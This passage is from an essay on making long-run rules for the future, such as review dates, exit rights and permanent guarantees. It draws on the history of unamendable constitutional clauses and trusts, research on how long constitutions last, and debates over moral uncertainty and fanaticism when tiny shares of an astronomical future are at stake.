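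Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. In *How to Make the Future Better*, Forethought recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse after a set period, such as 20 years, unless people renew them. The period could instead depend on how much computation has taken place, which makes sense if digital minds think much faster than people.

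A time limit can also make agreement easier. Intelsat, the project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements. Because these terms were temporary, other countries were more willing to join the United States in the project. Negotiations for a lasting agreement began after five years, and it came into force four years later. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew what Antarctica's resources would be worth.

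Somebody powerful could make a good clause lapse by blocking its renewal. Forethought notes that whoever is stronger when a deal expires can dictate the new terms, and that both sides may race to become stronger as the date approaches. A review date avoids part of this problem if the old clause stays in force until people agree on a replacement.

MacAskill's *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025) proposes starting with very short commitments. "Viatopia" is his word for a society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. The country leading in AI could call a constitutional convention lasting one month, and the delegates could adopt a constitution lasting one year. At each renewal they would have better AI advice and could decide how much longer they needed. One commenter replies that ever longer constitutions sound like a gradual slide into lock-in. Another worries that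 people who favour rapid progress will see a short pause as the start of an endless one.

Lengthening the intervals between reviews would reduce the total risk that a floor's reviews are abused. If each review carries a 0.2% risk of abuse, reviews every 20 years would pass the 6% limit after about 620 years. If the first review comes after 20 years and each interval is twice as long as the last, there are only 25 reviews in the first billion years, and the total risk stays just under 5%. If a mistake is discovered right after a review, the wait for the next one is about as long as the clause has already existed, but most discoveries should come early, when the waits are short.

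The guarantees could be revised even after settlers had left for distant galaxies. An amendment sent at the speed of light a million years after the first spacecraft left would still reach all but about 0.02% of the galaxies those spacecraft could have reached. *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes a scenario in which spacecraft build radio telescopes on arrival to receive further instructions. Settlers might refuse an amendment if star systems are easy to defend, so the enforcers travelling with them would have to be willing to apply it. But then anyone who captured the transmitter on Earth could rewrite the law for billions of galaxies, which may be a good reason to let the power to amend expire after some fixed time.

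The remaining option is exit, which lets people opt out of a clause without repealing it for everybody else. If 80% of the people a mistaken clause held back could opt out, the expected loss would fall from 3% to 0.6%, the same as with repeal. Unlike repeal, exit wouldn't let a bad majority take the clause away from people who wanted to keep it. Exit suits guarantees that protect the person who leaves, such as a share in the reserve, but not the cap or a ban on cruelty, which protect other people. Consent to leave also means little if somebody designed the mind to give it. A floor could disregard preferences that a designer instilled for that purpose, but this rule would be hard to apply to digital minds, since somebody has to choose the preferences they start with.

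## What do unamendable constitutional rules show about long-run costs?

Since at least 1669, people have written rules that later generations may not repeal. That year, the philosopher John Locke helped write a constitution for the colony of Carolina that he intended to last forever, as the constitutional scholar Richard Albert recounts in The Sun's *Made to Be Broken*. The colony's owners issued a revised version within a year. Many later attempts have lasted longer, and among these, rules that fixed somebody's share of power or money have mostly aged worse than rules that protected people from abuse. The sample is small, though, and all of these rules relied on people to enforce them.

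### From supermajorities to eternity clauses

In Britain, a simple majority in Parliament can change any law. Most countries with a written constitution require more to amend it, and the most common threshold is two-thirds of the legislature, according to *Norway's Enduring Constitution* (Ginsburg and Melton, 2014). Norway adds a delay, because an amendment proposed in one parliament can be adopted only after a new election. In the United States, an amendment normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states. The thirteen smallest states, which together have less than 5% of the population, could therefore block one.

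The legal threshold is an imperfect guide to how hard change is in practice. Congress could repeal the Sherman Antitrust Act by an ordinary vote, but *Interpreting an Unamendable Text* (2018) lists it among several basic statutes that lawyers treat as nearly permanent. Similarly, British politicians hold back from constitutional changes they have the votes to make.

An eternity clause forbids any majority to change a constitutional rule. The legal scholar Yaniv Roznai examined 742 national constitutions written between 1789 and 2013 and found such clauses in 212. They appear in 17% of the constitutions adopted before 1945, 27% of those from 1945 to 1988, and 54% of those from 1989 to 2013. ConstitutionNet's *Limitations to constitutional amendments* says the clauses usually cover core features of the state, human rights, minorities, religion, or matters that have caused bitter conflict, and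 it advises drafters not to use them lightly. They range from Norway's vague 1814 rule that no amendment may alter the "spirit" of the constitution to a very specific one in Fiji's 2013 constitution, which permanently protects the legal immunity of people involved in the country's coups.

### Equal votes for unequal states

Article V of the US Constitution forbids amendments that take away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent. In 1790 the largest state, Virginia, had about 13 times as many people as the smallest, Delaware. California now has about 67 times as many as Wyoming (DCReport, *Federal Dollars Flood Alaska, Kentucky; One Wyomingite Equals 67 Californians*). The 21 least populous states together have fewer people than California but elect 42 senators to California's two.

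Researchers have tested whether over-represented states receive more federal money. Gelman (2004), in *Overrepresentation of small states/provinces, and the USA Today effect*, reports that the federal government directly spent $7,200 per person in Wyoming and $5,600 in California in 2001. That gap is weak evidence on its own, since roads and post offices cost more per person in a sparsely populated state. *Representation and Public Policy* tracked spending across states and years, using 350 observations, and found that over-represented states tend to get more money per person.

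A cleverer design compares the two houses of Congress. Seats in the House of Representatives roughly follow population, so if small states do better in the Senate's spending bills than in the House's, their equal votes in the Senate are a likely reason. *Legislative Representation, Bargaining Power, and the Distribution of Federal Funds* made this comparison for earmarks, money that legislators reserve for particular local projects, and found a substantial advantage for small states in the Senate. Two factors explain over 80% of that advantage. Small states have more seats per person on the committee that writes the bills, and their votes can be won with less spending because their residents pay only a small part of the taxes that fund a project.

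The effect on the whole budget may be smaller. In *Why Do Small States Receive More Federal Money?*, Larcinese, Rizzo and Testa studied federal spending from 1978 to 2002 and argued that earlier work had mixed up the effects of state size and population growth. Fast-growing states lose out because budgets adjust slowly to new residents, which can look like an advantage for small states. An earlier version, *Do Small States Get More Federal Monies?* (2009), concluded that previous studies had grossly overestimated the effect of unequal representation.

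Even on a high estimate, the clause redirected only about 3% of the federal budget in 2001. This estimate assumes that the 21 least populous states all had Wyoming's advantage of $1,600 a person, and that the Senate caused all of it. The waste would have been smaller, because most of the redirected money still did somebody some good.

The clause may matter much more through the laws that the Senate blocks and the judges it confirms, but nobody knows how to put a value on those effects. We have no United States without the clause to use as a comparison. The union might not even have formed without it, because the small states made equal votes a condition of joining. Delaware had told its delegates to accept nothing less. The harm from the clause grows with the population gap between large and small states, but if the alternative in 1787 was no union at all, the clause may still have done more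 good than harm.

### A protected trade with an end date

Article V also barred any amendment before 1808 to the rule that stopped Congress from banning the import of enslaved people. Delegates from South Carolina and Georgia had insisted on protecting the trade. States could still ban it themselves, and by the late 1790s all of them had. But South Carolina reopened its ports to the trade in December 1803, and over the next four years ships brought about 40,000 captive Africans to Charleston.

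Congress passed a ban on importing enslaved people in March 1807, and it took effect on 1 January 1808, the first day the Constitution allowed. The end date therefore limited the harm from this clause, though the slaveholders who had won it kept enough power to protect slavery by other means. The enslaved population rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1860.

The United States then came close to adopting a far worse unamendable rule. In March 1861, two-thirds of both houses of Congress approved the Corwin Amendment, which would have barred any later amendment that let Congress abolish slavery in the states. Its supporters were respectable, and they offered it as a permanent guarantee in the hope of preventing a civil war. A handful of states ratified it, but the war began in April and the proposal lapsed. Four years later, the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery.

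### Money with instructions attached

Charitable trusts are the nearest private equivalent to a reserve. A donor sets aside property for a purpose, and trustees must follow the donor's instructions, potentially for ever. English and American law traditionally limited private family trusts to roughly the lifetime of someone already living plus 21 years, but exempted charities. Courts can revise a charity's purpose under a doctrine called cy-près ("as near as possible"), but normally only if the original purpose has become impossible, impractical or illegal.

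Stephen Girard, a Philadelphia banker who died in 1831, left a fortune for a boarding school for "poor white male orphans". The city ran it on those terms for more than a century. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled that a city board couldn't exclude Black children, so a local court handed the school to private trustees, who kept excluding them. The first Black pupils arrived in 1968, after another lawsuit and months of protests, so the racial restriction had lasted 137 years after Girard's death.

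Beryl Buck's trust shows how much a fixed share can grow in value. When she died in 1975, she left oil shares worth about $10 million to help the needy and for other charitable purposes in Marin County, California, one of the richest counties in the country. An oil company takeover soon raised their value to about $260 million. The foundation in charge asked a court to let it spend some of the money in poorer counties nearby. The court refused in 1986 because the money could still be spent in Marin, even if inefficiently.

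Benjamin Franklin, by contrast, set his trusts to end after 200 years. In 1790 he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, mostly to lend to young married craftsmen who had finished an apprenticeship. Apprenticeships declined long before the trusts ended and few people qualified, so the managers found other uses for the money. By 1990 the funds held about $5 million in Boston and $2 million in Philadelphia, and the cities and states could spend them as they wished.

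### Germany's debt brake

Germany's debt brake, added to its constitution in 2009, limits government borrowing. It allowed the federal government a deficit of up to 0.35% of GDP in normal times, with adjustments for recessions and an exception for emergencies. A two-thirds vote in both houses of parliament could amend it, so it was hard to change but not permanent.

Germany's debt brake had some success. Public debt fell from about 80% of GDP in 2010 to a little over 60% in 2024, and the Bundesbank's *Public finances* (2026) notes that Germany still has relatively low debt and the best possible credit rating. But the country also put off a lot of maintenance. In 2024, one research institute close to employers and another close to trade unions jointly estimated that Germany needed about €600 billion of extra public investment over ten years. The debt brake was not the only cause, since German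 planners are slow and governments could have raised taxes or cut other spending.

Governments began to work around the limit. They used the emergency exception from 2020 to 2023, and in 2022 they amended the constitution to create a separate €100 billion fund for the armed forces. When ministers moved €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund, the Constitutional Court struck down the transfer.

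Germany loosened its debt limit in March 2025. An election had just given parties outside the political centre more than a third of the seats, enough to block amendments, so the centrist parties recalled the outgoing parliament, where they still had a two-thirds majority. Dullien (2026), in *Reform der Schuldenbremse*, lists what they passed: unlimited borrowing for defence spending above 1% of GDP, a €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate over 12 years, and permission for the states to borrow 0.35% of GDP. To reach two-thirds, the package had to satisfy each of these parties. OSW (2025), a Polish research centre, describes how the Christian Democrats got money for the army while the Social Democrats and Greens got money for investment.

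The result was looser than many reformers had asked for. The Bundesbank's *How the debt brake could be developed further* accepts the extra borrowing temporarily, but warns that with unlimited borrowing for defence, sound public finances are no longer guaranteed. According to osna.fm's *Experts Given More Time for Proposals*, the government plans to borrow €186.1 billion in 2029, when the debt brake alone would allow €4.8 billion. The attempt to write a better permanent rule has stalled. In April 2026, Reuters' *Germany's debt brake reform fails to advance* relayed a newspaper report that the commission in charge couldn't agree. The commission made a late attempt at a flexible formula, but in July the Greens were still warning that it was about to fail.

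A rule that adjusted a little each year might have avoided both the neglected bridges and the sudden exemption. This is a guess, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine and doubts about American protection would have put pressure on any borrowing limit.

### An eternity clause that has hardly had to work

Germany also has the best-known eternity clause. In 1933, after arresting or intimidating many opponents, the Nazis gained dictatorial powers through a law that passed with the two-thirds majority needed to change the constitution. Article 79(3) of the 1949 constitution therefore forbids amendments that affect human dignity, the basic principles of a democratic and social federal state under the rule of law, the division of the country into states, or the states' participation in legislation. According to a review of Roznai's book *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments*, most experts at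 the time doubted that the clause would stop another descent into barbarism, but hoped it would at least deny a future dictator the appearance of legality.

Germany has amended the rest of its constitution more than 60 times since then, and the Constitutional Court has never struck down an amendment. In 1970 it upheld, by five votes to three, an amendment that let the government tap people's phones without telling them and without court review. The clause has probably deterred some proposals, but we can't count the ones that politicians never drafted. No would-be dictator has tested the clause from inside government.

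Its clearest cost so far is that it limits European integration. In 2009 the court ruled that Germany can't join a European federal state unless the German people first adopt a new constitution. If a united Europe would be much better than separate countries, this limit forecloses value, though the German people could still remove it by replacing the constitution.

Unlike the US guarantee of equal Senate representation, the federal part of Article 79(3) protects the existence of states and their role in making laws but guarantees nothing to any particular state. It therefore allowed three states to merge into one in 1952. It also allowed an ordinary amendment in 1990, when reunification added several small states, to give the largest states six votes each in the upper house while the smallest kept three.

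### A term limit that nobody could discuss

Honduras's 1982 constitution limited presidents to a single term and made the limit unamendable. Promoting re-election was punishable by five to ten years in prison and loss of citizenship, according to *The Honduran Supreme Court Renders Inapplicable Unamendable Constitutional Provisions* (Marsteintredet, 2015). Like the sample cap, the term limit was meant to keep anyone from accumulating too much power.

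In 2009 President Manuel Zelaya of Honduras planned a public vote on whether to call an assembly to write a new constitution. Opponents took this as an attack on the presidential term limit. On 28 June soldiers put him on a plane to Costa Rica, and Congress then removed him from office. Congress had no written power of impeachment (Landau 2015, *Honduras*), but its supporters argued that Zelaya had forfeited the presidency by advocating a change to the limit.

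After the coup, Landau writes, Honduras saw human rights abuses, lost a lot of foreign aid, was suspended from the Organization of American States for two years, and had more crime, with the highest murder rate in the world in 2012. Cocaine trafficking was already driving up the murder rate before the coup, so the clause is responsible for only part of this. But the ban on advocating change had made the crisis harder to resolve, because it turned a dispute that Hondurans could have settled by a vote into a question of who was a criminal.

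On 22 April 2015 a chamber of the Honduran Supreme Court unanimously set aside the presidential term limit, along with the penalties attached to it. Landau and Sheppard (2015), in *The Honduran Constitutional Chamber's Decision Erasing Presidential Term Limits*, note that the political forces behind the ruling had also ousted Zelaya over the limit six years earlier. By 2015 their own president wanted a second term, which he won in a badly disputed election in 2017. The clause's rigidity had harmed Honduras in 2009, and it still didn't protect the limit in 2015.

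Mexico's ban on presidential re-election has done better, although Congress can amend it and briefly loosened it in the 1920s. No president has served a second term under the 1917 constitution. Mexicans had fought a revolution partly over re-election, and that seems to have protected the ban better than an eternity clause would have.

### Which rules aged worse?

After its revolution, Portugal adopted a constitution in 1976 that made collective ownership of major industries an unamendable principle. By the 1980s most politicians wanted to privatise those industries, and in 1989 parliament amended the list of unamendable principles to remove that one.

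| Rule | What it fixed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Equal Senate votes, 1789 | Each state's share of power | Still in force, while the population gap grew from 13 to 1 to 67 to 1 |
| US slave-trade clause, 1789 | Freedom to import enslaved people | Expired in 1808, and Congress banned the trade that day |
| Girard's school, 1831 | Who could benefit from a fortune | Excluded Black children until 1968 |
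| Germany's Article 79(3), 1949 | Dignity, democracy and federalism | Still in force, with no amendment struck down |
| Buck's trust, 1975 | Which county got the money | Still in force after a court refused to widen it |
| Portugal's socialist clause, 1976 | Ownership of industry | Parliament removed it after 13 years |
| Honduras's term limit, 1982 | How long one person could rule | A coup in its defence, then a court set it aside |
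| Germany's debt brake, 2009 | Borrowing as a share of GDP | Large exemptions after 16 years |

The rules about shares and ownership did worst because they set numbers or named beneficiaries, and then populations, prices and threats changed. They also gave somebody a reason to defend the rule after its original purpose had faded. Wyoming, for example, is unlikely to agree to give up a senator, and Marin County fought hard to keep Buck's money.

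Protections for persons seem to have held up better over time, partly because their wording can be vague. Judges can update the meaning of "human dignity" without admitting it, and a rule whose meaning can change with each generation is only partly permanent. Permanent protections for people can also be harmful, as with Fiji's guarantee for the participants in its coups. The eight cases are also famous partly because their histories were eventful, and hardly anyone has studied the hundreds of eternity clauses with uneventful ones.

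If the pattern holds, it favours the reserve over the cap. A fixed reserve becomes a smaller part of the whole as the whole grows, whereas Buck's trust gave one county all of the growth. A fixed amount can still go out of date. The Seventh Amendment of 1791 guarantees a jury in federal civil cases worth more than $20, which was a large sum then and is a small one now. A reserve fixed in megawatts would at least not lose value to inflation. But the cap fixes shares of power, as the Senate clause does, and it would be hard to write one that made sense for actors who don't exist yet.

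### How long constitutions last

The case studies give little evidence of what is typical, so it helps to look at a large number of constitutions. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) traced every national constitution they could identify in independent states from 1789 to 2006. They found 792, of which 192 were still in force. They counted a constitution as ended when a country suspended it or replaced it without following its amendment procedure.

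Constitutions lasted 17 years on average. Half had ended by age 18, and only 19% reached 50. The average was about 12 years in Latin America and 32 in western Europe. The overall average fell from 21 years up to the First World War to 12 years since.

Elkins and his co-authors then estimated how a constitution's yearly risk of death depends on wars, coups, wealth, ethnic divisions and its design. To measure how easy a constitution was to amend, they predicted the chance of an amendment each year from its formal procedures, holding everything else at its average. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend than average.

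Their explanation is that a leader who runs into a limit will amend the constitution if possible and otherwise throw it out. In the 1930s Brazil's constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election, so he declared it void in 1937. In the 1990s Brazil had a more flexible constitution, and its president got an amendment allowing a second term.

This is evidence against rigidity, but weaker evidence for revisable guarantees than it looks. Brazil's constitution survived the 1990s because the country gave up its limit on the president. A floor that gave way in every crisis would score perfectly on survival but protect nobody. Countries with calm politics may also be more willing to choose easy amendment procedures, in which case the calm would explain some of the survival.

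The longest-lived constitutions are a poor guide to what works. By 2014, only 14 of more than 900 had reached 100 years, according to Ginsburg and Melton. The oldest, America's, is one of the hardest to amend, while the second oldest, Norway's, had 316 amendments by then. With so few survivors, anyone can find one that supports their theory and overlook the hundreds of similar constitutions that failed.

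### Amendment rules or amendment habits

Seven years after writing the lifespan study with a third co-author, Ginsburg and Melton doubted that amendment rules mattered much. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), they proposed that countries have an "amendment culture", a shared attitude to whether changing the constitution is normal. They measured it by how often a country had amended its previous constitution. Across 790 constitutions, this measure predicted the amendment rate better than the formal rules did. For some rules, higher voting thresholds were even associated with more amendments.

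One weakness of this measure is that countries often keep the same amendment procedure when they write a new constitution, so the old constitution's amendment rate may reflect the procedure as well as the culture.

In *Constitutional Rigidity and Amendment Rate*, Tsebelis (2025) reran the test on 103 democracies. He built an index of rigidity from the number of bodies that must agree and the majority required in each, and asked experts which amendments had been important. He found that strict rules reliably make amendments rare, but lax rules don't necessarily make them frequent. He estimates that moving from the flexible end of the index (0.5) to near the rigid end (1.5) cuts the share of years with any amendment from about 37% to 7%, and the share with an important amendment from about 18% to under 3%.

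His result may explain why earlier studies found so little. If lax rules lead to many amendments in one country and none in the next, a straight line will fit the data badly. But culture still matters where rules are lax, and it can defeat the intentions behind a rule. Contiades and Fotiadou (2016), in *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability*, give the example of Greece, which requires an election between the two stages of an amendment so that voters have a say. Greek voters choose a party for other reasons and mostly ignore the amendments. Distrust between the parties is the real obstacle to change there.

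It is harder to tell whether rigid constitutions make countries poorer or worse governed, because most of the research is about length. Tsebelis's *Time Inconsistency and Other Correlates of Constitutional Length* finds that democracies with longer constitutions have lower incomes and more corruption, but the link with income nearly disappears after controlling for corruption. It also describes a stronger study by Adam Brown, who followed 49 American states for 20 years. Longer state constitutions predicted lower income per head, higher unemployment, more inequality and less policy innovation later, but poor economic results didn't predict longer constitutions.

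Brown found no relationship between a constitution's length and how hard it was to amend, so his results are evidence against putting too much into a constitution rather than against locking it. They support keeping a floor short, but they don't measure how much future value would be lost by making three short clauses permanent.

### How rigid rules gave way

People found unofficial ways around almost every rigid rule in this history, most often through the courts. The US adopted 15 amendments in the first third of its Constitution's life, seven in the second and only five in the third, according to *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?*. But American law kept changing because the Supreme Court reinterpreted the text. Norway's politicians turned a monarchy into a parliamentary democracy even though their constitution prohibited changes to its spirit.

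Other exits from unamendable rules were more disruptive. Vargas voided a constitution, Honduran soldiers deported a president, and Americans fought a civil war before they abolished slavery. There may also be legal workarounds that nobody has had to use. Albert's *America's Amoral Constitution* argues that no American rule is unamendable. Congress and the states could, for example, repeal the protection for equal Senate votes and then change the allocation of votes, much as Portugal did with its industries.

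All of these ways out depend on people who can change their minds, disobey, or lose a fight. An AI enforcer with fixed values and overwhelming force could block them all, and the historical record would then greatly understate the harm a bad clause can do. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that giving every state equal votes in the Senate makes American government 1% worse each year than it would otherwise be. The loss since 1789 would add up to a little over two years of good government. If the clause lasted a billion years, the loss would be ten million years.

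Perfect enforcement would also have made good clauses more valuable, because courts and armies have broken those too. It would have preserved Honduras's presidential term limit in 2015. But if the states had ratified the Corwin Amendment, perfect enforcement would have stopped Congress from ever abolishing slavery.

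## How should a tiny fraction of an astronomical total be weighed?

A floor that reserved a star for everyone now alive would take only about 10^-11 of the affectable universe. By one well-known estimate, the affectable universe could hold 10^58 lives, so that fraction could hold 10^47. Counted this way, the floor would foreclose more than 10^37 possible lives for each of the eight billion people it protects.

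A reserve does the same for people now alive however large the future is, so stating the loss as a share of the future instead of in lives doesn't solve the problem. We still have to compare eight billion actual lives with 10^47 possible ones, and the answer depends on which moral theory is right and on what to do when nobody is sure which one is.

### Where 10^58 comes from

The estimate is from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he counts lives much as he had for the Virgo Supercluster but includes every star that spacecraft could reach. Those stars could power at least 10^85 computer operations, enough for 10^58 digital lives of a century each. Without digital minds, the figure is about 10^35, assuming that a tenth of stars have a planet fit for people and that each of those planets holds a billion people for a billion years.

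Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, points out that both numbers are estimates of how many people could exist, not how many we should expect. Newberry's own estimate is about 10^14 lives if humanity stays on Earth for another million years, with 11 billion lives a century. Settling the solar system raises this to 10^27. Settling the affectable universe gives about 10^45 biological lives, or 10^54 digital ones if each mind uses 20 watts and together they use 1% of the starlight.

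Newberry's overall estimate is about 10^30 expected lives, which is hard to reconcile with the last of those figures. Even a one-in-a-million chance of a future with 10^54 lives would add 10^48 expected lives. An average over scenarios this different depends almost entirely on the probability of the biggest one, which is also the one we know least about. The unit is uncertain too, since a "life" here means something morally equivalent to a human life, and minds that can copy themselves or merge may not be countable this way.

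Another reason to doubt the large numbers is purely statistical. If 10^58 people will ever live, it's an extraordinary coincidence that we are among the first 100 billion or so. Philosophers still disagree about this argument, known as the Doomsday Argument. One reply is that a person is more likely to exist if more people ever exist, which exactly cancels the effect. Newberry adds that the argument could only give a starting estimate, to be revised using what we know about physics and the risks humanity faces.

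### How a tiny credence can decide the matter

A person's credence in a theory is how likely they think it is to be true. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) compare rules for acting when credence is split between moral theories, using the example of Kira choosing her dinner. Kira has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that the welfare of vertebrates matters as well, 10% that the welfare of all animals does, and 20% in an absolute ban on eating pork.

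If Kira follows the theory she finds most likely, she orders the pork pie, which she would enjoy most. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine with clams, which has a 50% chance. But on the human-welfare theory only a slightly nicer dinner is at stake, while on the other theories she might be doing something terrible. Taking the stakes into account would probably lead her to the lentil curry.

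This last rule is called maximising expected choiceworthiness. Kira scores each dish by how choiceworthy it is on each theory, multiplies each score by her credence in that theory, and adds up the results. The rule treats uncertainty about morality just as expected value treats uncertainty about facts. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) defends it at book length.

Suppose that without the floor, the eight billion people now alive would all die early, and that a life counts for the same amount on every theory. Suppose also that somebody has credence t in the total view and puts the rest in the person-affecting view. In expectation, the floor then loses t × 10^47 lives and saves about 8 × 10^9. Under the rule, this person would have to reject the floor if t were above about 8 × 10^-38, even if they were almost certain that the total view is false.

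The threshold depends heavily on the number of future lives.

| Estimate of future lives | Lives the floor forgoes | Credence in the total view that is enough to reject the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10^58 (Bostrom, digital) | 10^47 | 8 × 10^-38 |
| 10^54 (Newberry, digital) | 10^43 | 8 × 10^-34 |
| 10^45 (Newberry, biological) | 10^34 | 8 × 10^-25 |
| 10^35 (Bostrom, biological) | 10^24 | 8 × 10^-15 |
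| 10^30 (Newberry, overall) | 10^19 | 8 × 10^-10 |

Even in the last row, less than one part in a billion is enough. Newberry and Ord regard this kind of fanaticism as one of the two main objections to the rule. Their example is a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a person. This theory could determine everything we do even though hardly anyone believes it.

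### Giving every theory an equal say

Their other objection is that there is no widely accepted way to compare choiceworthiness between theories. The calculation above assumed that a life is worth the same on the total view as on the person-affecting view. Neither theory implies this, though it seems natural. Someone could just as consistently hold that, if the person-affecting view is true, each existing person matters a trillion times more than a life does on the total view.

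One way to get a common scale is to rescale each theory's scores so that its best option scores 1 and its worst scores 0. The table does this for three options. The figure of 0.9 is an assumption, based on the idea that one star per person would give people most of what they could want.

| Option | Lives | Total view | Person-affecting view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use everything to create new lives | 10^58 | 1 | 0 |
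| Adopt the floor and use the rest for new lives | 10^58 − 10^47 | 1 − 10^-11 | 0.9 |
| Keep everything for people now alive | 8 × 10^9 | about 0 | 1 |

The floor now loses only 10^-11 on the total view and gains 0.9 on the person-affecting view. It beats using everything for new lives unless credence in the person-affecting view is about 10^-11 or less. It also beats keeping everything for people alive today if credence in the total view is above about 9%.

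Rescaling has some serious faults, although the usual justification for it is attractive. The justification is that theories should have equal influence before we weight them by credence, so none should get extra influence just because its scores are large numbers.

The biggest problem is that the result depends on options nobody intends to choose. Suppose we delete the last row of the table, an option that would have lost anyway. The floor is then the worst remaining option on the total view and the best on the person-affecting view, so it scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second. It now wins only if credence in the person-affecting view is above 50%, whereas the threshold was 10^-11 with the last row included.

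Adding a terrible option can also matter. If somebody could also torture everyone now alive, and this would be a million times worse for them than getting nothing, then the difference the floor makes shrinks to about a millionth of the person-affecting scale, and the threshold rises to about one in 100,000. We could avoid this by rescaling over everything anyone could ever do, but then we would have to decide what that includes.

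Equal say also removes some of the sensitivity to stakes that made the rule attractive in Kira's case. If astronomers found that the reachable universe was a thousand times larger, a rescaled total view would give each galaxy a thousandth of its former weight. It seems odd that discovering more of something valuable should make each part of it matter less. Newberry and Ord mention a different method, which gives each theory's scores the same variance and so uses all of the options rather than only the two extremes. For the three options in the table, it gives nearly the same threshold, and it too depends on which options are listed.

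### The case for fanaticism

A rule isn't necessarily wrong because it lets a credence of 10^-37 decide something. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues that rejecting fanaticism is worse than accepting it. Fanaticism here is the claim that for any sure benefit, and any probability above zero, there is some finite benefit so large that a chance of it at that probability is better. Wilkinson's argument is about small probabilities of good outcomes rather than small credences in theories.

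In Wilkinson's main example, a donor can spend $2,000 either on bednets that are certain to save one person from malaria or on research into computing with positronium. Positronium is an exotic form of matter that may be common in the far future, and computing with it might let people live indefinitely. On a total view, maximising expected value would favour the research even if it had only one chance in 10^100 of working. Most people find this absurd. Wilkinson replies that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one experiment, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

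Beckstead and Thomas (2023) also present a positive argument as a story in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 99.9%, which seems a good deal. He then offers a hundred years, with the probability reduced by another 0.1%. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and barely lowers the probability. After 50,000 swaps you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 happy years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and you die that night.

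Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory has one of three unpleasant implications. The first is recklessness, which means taking all the swaps and is nearly the same as Wilkinson's fanaticism. The second is timidity, which means refusing a swap at some point because no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a tiny fall in its probability. The third is that each ticket is better than the one before, yet the last isn't better than the first. This violates transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

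Timidity can lead to odd choices. Suppose ten billion happy years is already close to the most a life can be worth. One coin toss offers ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another offers 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. A timid person may prefer the first toss, to avoid the extra second of misery.

A timid person's choices can also depend on unrelated facts. If value has an upper limit and life went wonderfully in some remote galaxy long ago, the universe may already be near the limit, and ending poverty on Earth would then add almost no value. Wilkinson makes the same point about ancient Egypt, which nobody should need to study before deciding whether to adopt a floor.

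Recklessness has its own problems. Suppose a coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize is 2 lives saved if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. The expected number of lives saved is infinite, so a reckless person prefers this gamble to any prize it could yield, and would give up whatever they won to play again.

### Russell's objections

Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, finds a flaw in the argument from distant places. The argument relies on separability, the principle that if one option is better than another, it remains better when we add the same faraway events to both. Russell shows that separability conflicts with an even more basic principle.

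Russell compares the coin-tossing gamble, W, with two gambles, X and Y, that have the same odds but one life fewer in every prize. W is clearly better than either, so by separability, playing W both here and in a distant galaxy must be better than playing X here and Y there. Russell links X and Y with one extra coin. If it lands heads, X pays one life and Y pays one life less than twice W's prize. If it lands tails, they swap. Either way, X and Y together pay exactly twice W's prize, as do two copies of W that share the same tosses. The pair of Ws would therefore have to be better than X and Y together, even though both pairs always pay the same total.

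Wilkinson's second argument concerns the ancient Indus Valley, which historians know less about than Egypt. If fanaticism is false, a risky option is sometimes better than a safe one while you are unsure what happened there, even though you know that learning the truth, whatever it is, would change your mind. That looks irrational. But Russell proves that the principle behind this objection, together with the same basic principle, implies that fanaticism is false. A fanatic has the same problem with gambles like W.

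Weaker versions of both principles, which avoid gambles with infinitely many possible prizes, do support fanaticism. Russell doesn't know whether fanaticism is true, and concludes that every consistent view in this area is strange. So rationality doesn't require anyone to let a credence of 10^-37 settle the question of the floor, but anyone who refuses has to give up something else that seems obvious.

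### If value has a limit

The best-known way to avoid fanaticism is to say that value, or the utility we assign to it, has an upper limit. But a bounded function of the total number of good lives still increases with that total, so 10^58 lives rank above 10^58 minus 10^47. If nothing else were at stake, someone with this view would reject the floor, just as someone with a linear view would.

A limit on total value changes how much the loss matters compared with other things. Suppose the first 10^56 lives bring total value halfway to the limit, the next 10^56 cover half of the remaining distance, and so on. In a future with 10^58 lives, the 10^47 forgone lives would then count for only as much as 8 × 10^16 lives in a nearly empty universe, because each extra life adds so little. If we compare theories on raw numbers, a credence of one in ten million in this view is still enough to reject the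 floor. But if it took only 5 × 10^55 lives to get halfway, all 10^47 together would count for less than a single life in a nearly empty universe. The position of the limit therefore matters a great deal, and nobody has a principled way to choose it.

One of Russell's models is more favorable to the floor. It sets separate limits on nearby and faraway value and adds the two together. If Earth counts as the nearby part, then once the distant galaxies are close to their limit, no number of extra lives there can make up for a large loss here, so having the floor would be better. The drawback is that moving happy people from one galaxy to another could make the world better or worse, even if their lives stayed exactly the same.

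Finding a bounded theory more convincing is also not enough to avoid recklessness, as Beckstead and Thomas show. Suppose that you and every theory you take seriously rank options by expected utility, and that you follow those theories whenever they all agree. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that your utility scale is a weighted sum of theirs. If one of those scales has no upper limit, the sum has none either, so any credence in a reckless theory makes you reckless. Rescaling avoids this only by changing the weights whenever the stakes change, which is why its results depend so much on the list of options.

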